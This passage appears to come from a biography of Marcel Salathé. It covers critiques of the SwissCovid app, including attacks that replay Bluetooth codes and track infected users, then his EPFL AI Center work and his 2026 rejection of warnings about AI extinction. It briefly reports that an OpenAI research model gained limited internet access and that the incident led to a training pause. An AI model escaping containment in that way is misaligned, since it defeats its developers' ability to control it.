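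Several of the study's authors had designed DP-3T, others worked for the federal offices responsible for the app, and EPFL received foundation money to develop it. They did publish the numbers a critic would need. Johns Hopkins' review of the preprint, *Early Evidence of Effectiveness of Digital Contact Tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland*, concluded that missing data and the app's decentralised design made its effectiveness hard to quantify.

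The harshest assessment came from Serge Vaudenay, a professor of cryptography at EPFL, and the security specialist Martin Vuagnoux, who argued that the app's effect was "at most marginal". In *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals* (2022), they followed the figures into the second wave. The table shows their national numbers beside those of the first study, whose period overlaps with September.

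| Period in 2020 | Confirmed cases | Codes entered | Tested because of the app (estimate) | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July–10 September | 12,456 | 1,645 | 65 | 0.52% |
| 1–30 September | 11,463 | 1,867 | 67 | 0.58% |
| 1–15 October | 22,555 | 2,916 | 121 | 0.54% |
| 16–31 October | 100,057 | 12,453 | 180 | 0.18% |

The share fell just when the health services most needed help. In Zurich, manual tracing and testing quickly reached their limits in October, according to *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade*. The overloaded testing system may have kept some users the app had warned from getting a test, so the drop does not necessarily mean the app became worse at finding contacts.

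Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also doubted that the app had discovered the 41 people in the first study. At that time, people warned by SwissCovid were entitled to a free test, while people quarantined by contact tracers had to pay for one if they had no symptoms. Some may therefore have named the app even though tracers had already reached them. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux thought it "very likely" that this was true of all 41, but the forms don't show whether they were right.

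A second dispute is over whether the app sped up quarantine. *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications* reports that, in the Zurich study, contacts from outside the household who received an app warning within seven days went into quarantine about a day earlier than others. The researchers took this as evidence that such apps help to interrupt transmission. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux replied that people who install a tracing app may simply be more careful, and that of the 73 people the app warned within a week, only 9 heard from it before a contact tracer reached them. The second point seriously weakens the case for the app, although the study recruited its participants through the canton's contact tracers and so would have missed most people whom only the app had reached.

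People who tested positive were less likely to report it through the app later in the pandemic. In *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App*, Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2022) found that users entered codes for 9.9% of positive tests in the Alpha wave of early 2021, 3.9% in the Delta wave and 4.6% in the Omicron wave. The share of people who entered a code after receiving one fell from 64% to 32% and then to 27%. During Alpha, 7 of the 37 warned users who took a test were positive. This rate of 19% was about three times that of the general population, although the sample was small. By Omicron, both rates were about 41%.

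Daniore and colleagues judged that the app had "mostly worked, as reasonably expected", with room for improvement. The authorities switched it off on 1 April 2022. By then 205,000 positive tests had triggered warnings.

Britain's app, which used the same Apple and Google system, seems to have done better. A study in Nature estimated that it prevented 300,000 to 600,000 cases in late 2020. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux called that estimate highly speculative but accepted some of the figures behind it. In England and Wales, 72% of app users who tested positive agreed to share their keys, while Vaudenay and Vuagnoux estimated the Swiss share at 43%. British users received the test result in the app and could report it with a tap, while Swiss users had to wait for a 12-digit code, sometimes for days. The way the health services delivered the codes thus probably contributed to SwissCovid's weakness.

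### Privacy and security objections

Bluetooth measures distance badly. The app counted a contact in full if the signal had lost less than 55 decibels on the way, and at half value between 55 and 63. In laboratory tests that Vaudenay and Vuagnoux cite, 57.3% of signals passed the stricter threshold at 1.5 metres, but so did 45.6% at 3 metres. Phones also listened only about once every four minutes, and the app needed roughly four detections to count 15 minutes. For people moving around, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux modelled the number of detections as random with an average of λ = 15/4. The chance of at least four is then

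1 − (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) × e^−λ ≈ 0.52

so the app would miss almost half of such contacts.

They object that an attacker could record codes at a hospital, where many people are about to test positive, and rebroadcast them elsewhere within about two hours to trigger false warnings. They also object that a decentralised system can reveal who has reported an infection. A photographer could record the codes from a celebrity's phone and later check whether they matched a published key. Shops and hotels, which often know their customers' names, could do the same.

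The developers, Troncoso and colleagues, had already conceded part of this, writing that others could track infected users within a small area, limited by the number of Bluetooth receivers installed. To make tracking harder, they recommended a new seed every two or four hours, but Apple and Google chose a new key once a day. Another of the developers' designs let users withhold the codes from particular hours, such as a Friday night.

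Salathé replied in his slides that the app should combine a strong effect on the epidemic with "acceptable privacy risks". He argued that "non-pragmatic" critics in both privacy and epidemiology rejected any solution that was not the best by their own standard. He complained that television had broadcast, without correction, a passer-by's claim that the app told the government where people went. This complaint was justified, because SwissCovid collected no location data. He also objected to a report in which a retired engineer picked up Bluetooth signals from 80 metres away. His critics had a better case on this point, because the attack on a celebrity depends on picking up signals at that range.

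The two sides also disagreed about openness, the issue over which Salathé had left PEPP-PT. His slides describe the software as open source. That was true of DP-3T, but not of Apple and Google's part, which broadcast the codes and did the matching. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also said that SwissCovid excluded people whose phones lacked the two companies' software, and that the government had bent the law to suit the companies.

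They also accused the developers of "scientific lobbying", because many members of the DP-3T group also sat on the Task Force. Salathé was one of them, and the white paper cites both his March 2020 article and Task Force briefs in support of contact tracing. The government was therefore getting some of its advice about the app from people who had designed it, though this does not make the advice wrong.

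In a survey from the autumn of 2020, respondents cited a perceived lack of usefulness more often than privacy worries as their reason for not using SwissCovid (36.8% versus 22.4%), and 22.8% said they had no suitable phone.

### Scientists, politicians and CH++

On 2 January 2021 the Bern newspaper Der Bund published an interview in which Salathé said the pandemic had strongly politicised him. Relations between the Task Force and the government were tense by then. A week later Althaus announced his resignation from the Task Force and wrote on Twitter that politicians "must finally learn to face science on an equal footing". He was responding to a newspaper article about ministers annoyed that the Task Force shared its findings and advice with the public, according to Le News' *Covid tension rises between Switzerland's scientists and politicians* (2021).

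At the end of February, a parliamentary committee voted 13 to 10, with 2 abstentions, that only the Federal Council and Parliament should inform the public about the government's measures. The text did not mention the Task Force, but the media took it as an attempt to silence its members. A week later the committee approved a clarification by 12 to 11. The ministers and the committee majority had an argument for their position, since voters can hold elected politicians responsible for a measure but not scientific advisers. Yet the Task Force's independence would have been less useful to the public if its members could not say when they disagreed.

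Salathé said he left because of the state's technical backlog, while Althaus left over how politicians treated scientists. Salathé had experienced the backlog directly with SwissCovid, when some users received their codes days after their test results. He later co-founded CH++, a political group that campaigns for better use of science and technology in government. Like the Task Force, CH++ has no decision-making power, but its members are free to campaign. Salathé has continued to comment on the handling of the pandemic, and in November 2023 he discussed on air a study that found a need for better cooperation during the crisis.

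## Co-directing the EPFL AI Center and speaking on AI risk, 2023–2026

### The EPFL AI Center

That same month, EPFL opened its AI Center with Salathé and Pascal Frossard as co-directors. Frossard is a professor of electrical engineering whose research includes machine learning and image analysis. EPFL announced the opening on 14 November 2023 in Rochat's *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center* (2023). Salathé was still co-director in November 2026.

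The Center links researchers who already work in different parts of the school. According to its website, its members include more than 100 professors. At the opening, Salathé said its activities would include Applied Machine Learning Days, the conference he had helped start, and new educational and strategic initiatives. Rochat did not say how the two directors would divide the work.

The EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* names Salathé and Frossard as the Center's founders and lists a team of 14, including an executive director. The Center coordinates AI teaching across EPFL and offers courses to people outside it. It offers companies a partnership programme, fellowships and a start-up track. It also has a Geneva initiative on AI for humanitarian work.

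The Center and its counterpart at ETH Zurich form the Swiss National AI Institute. The institute's first project, the Swiss AI Initiative, began in December 2023 with 20 million francs and more than 10 million hours of processor time on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, equivalent to running a thousand graphics chips for almost 14 months. Researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre used Alps to train Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. They publish its code and document its training data so others can inspect and adapt it. A year later, the Swiss company Proton added a newer version to its AI assistant, as Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*.

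The credit for Apertus belongs to others, including Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, whom Anchisi names as co-leads. The Swiss AI Initiative lists Frossard, Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut as voting members from the EPFL AI Center. Salathé has helped explain the model to the public by interviewing its lead researchers on the podcast he hosts for the Center, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Inside AI Podcast*.

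### The citizens' assembly of 2025

Salathé was more directly involved in a citizens' assembly on AI, which the Center organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. The organisers used a weighted draw to choose 40 of those willing to attend, so that the group would resemble the region's population. The group met for four days. Salathé helped organise the assembly and gave the opening lecture on the history and workings of AI. He spoke again the next day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, the organisation he had co-founded.

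People answered the questionnaire before any of these talks. Of those who replied, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking. About 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Universities were trusted to develop AI responsibly by 57%, and technology companies by 10%. Only about one person in ten replied, so the figures may overstate how strongly the whole population feels.

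The 40 participants called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. Yet on average, they viewed AI more favourably by the end than at the start. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

### The 2025 book and earlier remarks on risk

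In 2025, Salathé also published *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Compass: Artificial Intelligence"), an introduction to AI for general readers. The book explains how AI works, how far it has entered daily life, and what opportunities and problems it brings. The publisher presents it as a guide for people who want to shape their own future during "the greatest technological revolution of all time", and raises questions including how to keep control in a fast-changing world and how to use AI without being ruled by it.

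Pascal Couchepin, a former member of the Federal Council, reviewed the French translation. In *How do you keep up with AI?* (2026) he quoted Salathé's claim that AI is "the most important invention in the history of mankind", and thought it perhaps a little rash.

Much of what Salathé said publicly about AI before autumn 2026 concerned its practical effects. In October 2025 he gave a talk titled *Working in science in the age of AI* at the physics laboratory CERN, on how AI changes research. His podcast guests discussed energy use, education, start-ups and drug design. In one episode he and Bob West, an EPFL professor, discussed the risks of AI "as a self-improving actor", according to the Center's summary.

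Rochat had also connected the Center's opening with the Bletchley Declaration, in which Switzerland and other countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They signed it at a summit on AI safety in November 2023. Neither Rochat's reference nor the podcast summary is a statement by Salathé, and it is unclear whether he had given an opinion on human extinction before September 2026. He may not have changed his mind, since a person can worry about dependence on AI, or on the companies that own it, and still consider extinction practically impossible.

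### The warnings of September 2026

Salathé was drawn into a debate that began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and explained why on X. Coxon wrote that the people building AI seriously believed it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and makes itself more capable. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The heads of the large AI companies also voiced alarm.

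Bolzern (2026) described these events in *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik*, published in the Swiss newspaper Blick on 14 September. Coxon's post had 170 million views by then. Bolzern quoted Salathé as the opposing voice, saying that everyone will die one day, "but not because of AI". Salathé expected AI to lengthen lives through its role in health care.

Two days later the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger published a longer interview, which the news agency ATS summarised in Corriere del Ticino's *Moriremo tutti, ma non a causa dell'IA* (2026). In November Salathé wrote an article for the French site Atlantico.

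Others in Europe held similar views. In *Don't believe the doomers*, Clark and Haeck (2026) reported for Politico that leading technology executives and cybersecurity experts were calling the fear of extinction hype, and saw the underlying problem as one of computer security. By contrast, the Lucerne ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger had told the Tages-Anzeiger nine days before Salathé's interview that warning about AI is not scaremongering (University of Lucerne, *Tages-Anzeiger*, 2026). There is no known direct reply to Salathé, so the objections that follow are general or rest on later events.

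### Whether the risk is "in essence" zero

The Tages-Anzeiger asked Salathé whether the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, was zero. He answered that it essentially was, although as a scientist he should never say 0%. He said that forecasts like Hubinger's were numbers picked at random, without any evidence, and called them "extremely irresponsible".

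He is right that nobody has measured this probability. An epidemiologist can estimate how deadly a disease is by counting cases and deaths, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. According to Bolzern, he has given almost the same warning since 2022, which suggests a settled opinion more than a response to new findings.

The lack of data leaves the probability uncertain, though, and does not bring it down to zero. A rough calculation shows how little the record so far can decide between the two men. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk in each year is

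1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1%. AI chatbots have been in wide public use for about four years. If the yearly risk had been 1% throughout, the chance of surviving those four years would have been 0.9^(4/10) ≈ 0.96. With no risk at all, it would have been 1. Humanity's survival so far therefore favours Salathé by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. It favours him even less if most of the danger comes from future systems that are more capable than today's, as Coxon's warning implies.

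Salathé would need an argument about the technology itself to get from "unknown" to "practically zero", such as a reason why no AI system could obtain the means to kill everyone, or why people would always be able to stop it in time. The objections ATS quotes are mainly about the number and the companies' conduct. The small risk he concedes also matters, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion people dying comes to eight million deaths on average.

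Salathé added that a company creates a serious problem, including a psychological one, when it describes its own AI as hard to control. Fear can do harm, which is a reason to choose words carefully, but that harm has no bearing on whether the description is accurate. Four days after the interview appeared, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company gave this account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). The incident is evidence that developers have real trouble containing their systems, but we can infer little from it about how likely extinction is.

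### Calling for a slowdown while building on

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development and for rules. Salathé found this absurd. He asked readers to imagine the head of Roche, the Basel drug company, insisting that drug development must slow down while the company kept making medicines as before. Salathé said people would rightly conclude that the executive had lost his mind, but they treat such behaviour as normal in AI.

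The comparison leaves out what happens when only one company stops. If two companies both think their race is dangerous and one stops alone, the other takes its customers and the danger remains. Each may therefore keep building and still sincerely want a rule that binds both. Roche's head has no need to ask for such a rule, because regulators already require every drug company to run clinical trials before it sells a new medicine.

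This defence is also convenient for the AI companies, since it would excuse almost anything a rival might do first. They would be more believable if they sometimes accepted a disadvantage on their own, as OpenAI has done to a small extent. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The pause after the internet incident lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

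The August pause came before the interview, so the executives were not quite doing nothing about their own warnings. But Salathé's criticism largely holds on this point, because both pauses were short, the first covered only part of the training, and OpenAI went back to building more capable models afterwards. Nobody would say a drug company was slowing down drug development if it briefly halted production over a fault in its factory.

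### Regulatory capture

Salathé attributes the warnings to financial motives. He told the Tages-Anzeiger that the companies want to protect their enormous investments, and that regulatory barriers would make it harder for new competitors. Atlantico's *L'IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026) similarly reports his view that the talk of catastrophe serves mainly to keep competitors out of the market. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving established companies.

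Rules can have this effect because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome such a law, although legislators can prevent the problem by exempting small developers.

The claim can be tested against a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, a month after the interview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety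 advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The draft bill counts against the specific motive Salathé described, using fear of extinction to build barriers against competitors. If that were Anthropic's aim, one would expect a stricter bill, because a light law is easier for newcomers to obey too. The draft better fits a broader suspicion of self-interest, because a company also gains by helping to write a weak national law that replaces stricter state laws. This is consistent with Salathé's earlier remark that some rules would suit the "AI bosses" by giving them a legal framework.

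The explanation fits the researchers less well. Hubinger was already giving his warning in 2022, when Anthropic was a small start-up that high barriers could have hurt. By September 2026 Bolzern put the company's value at about $965 billion. Coxon had left Anthropic and was attacking the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics and a pioneer of neural networks, has warned for years. He left Google in 2023, so he has no employer's market position to defend.

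A company can profit from saying something true, so even a proven motive would not make its warning false. Likewise, Salathé is not wrong just because he co-directs a centre that works with industry and helps to fund open models, whose developers might be burdened by strict rules. His company AIcrowd also hosted an AI safety contest in 2026.

Distrust of the companies can also lead to the opposite conclusion about regulation. In a survey by his own Center, most respondents wanted strict public oversight, and very few trusted technology companies. For someone with both opinions, the companies' self-interest is a reason for the state to write the rules without them.

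### Longer lives and Europe's place

To support his claim that AI will lengthen lives, Salathé cited foreseeable progress on antiviral drugs and new antibiotics, and a rapidly growing understanding of medical processes. His podcast guests have included Stef van Grieken, whose company Cradle uses AI to design proteins for drugs and other products, and Charlotte Bunne of EPFL, who is developing computer models of cells to predict how well treatments will work. In the Center's survey, 56% of respondents thought AI would significantly improve health care and diagnosis, and 14% disagreed.

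But this is also a forecast, because new drugs have to pass clinical trials and reach patients before anyone can measure an effect on life expectancy. Salathé offers a plausible mechanism, not just a number, but he holds his hopes to a looser standard of evidence than he applies to Hubinger's fears. The two predictions are also compatible, since AI could save many lives over the next few years and still cause a catastrophe later. Coxon objected to the race to self-improving superintelligence, which a society could slow while still using more specialised programs to find antibiotics.

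In an article for Atlantico, Salathé applied the argument to Europe. According to the site's summary, the real risk is that fear will paralyse the continent and it will miss the industrial revolution of its generation. In Switzerland, Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, raised a related practical concern, citing dependence on foreign systems as a reason for adopting Apertus.

It is less clear that fear holds Europe back. In the Center's survey, 87% of respondents had already used an AI tool, although most were worried about losing control of the technology. The European executives whom Clark and Haeck describe were dismissing the warnings, and the European Union had already relaxed the timetable of its main AI law, the AI Act. In July 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on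 AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Falling behind would be a real loss for Europe, but it would not protect Europe from the catastrophe Hubinger fears, which would kill people everywhere, whichever country had built the system.
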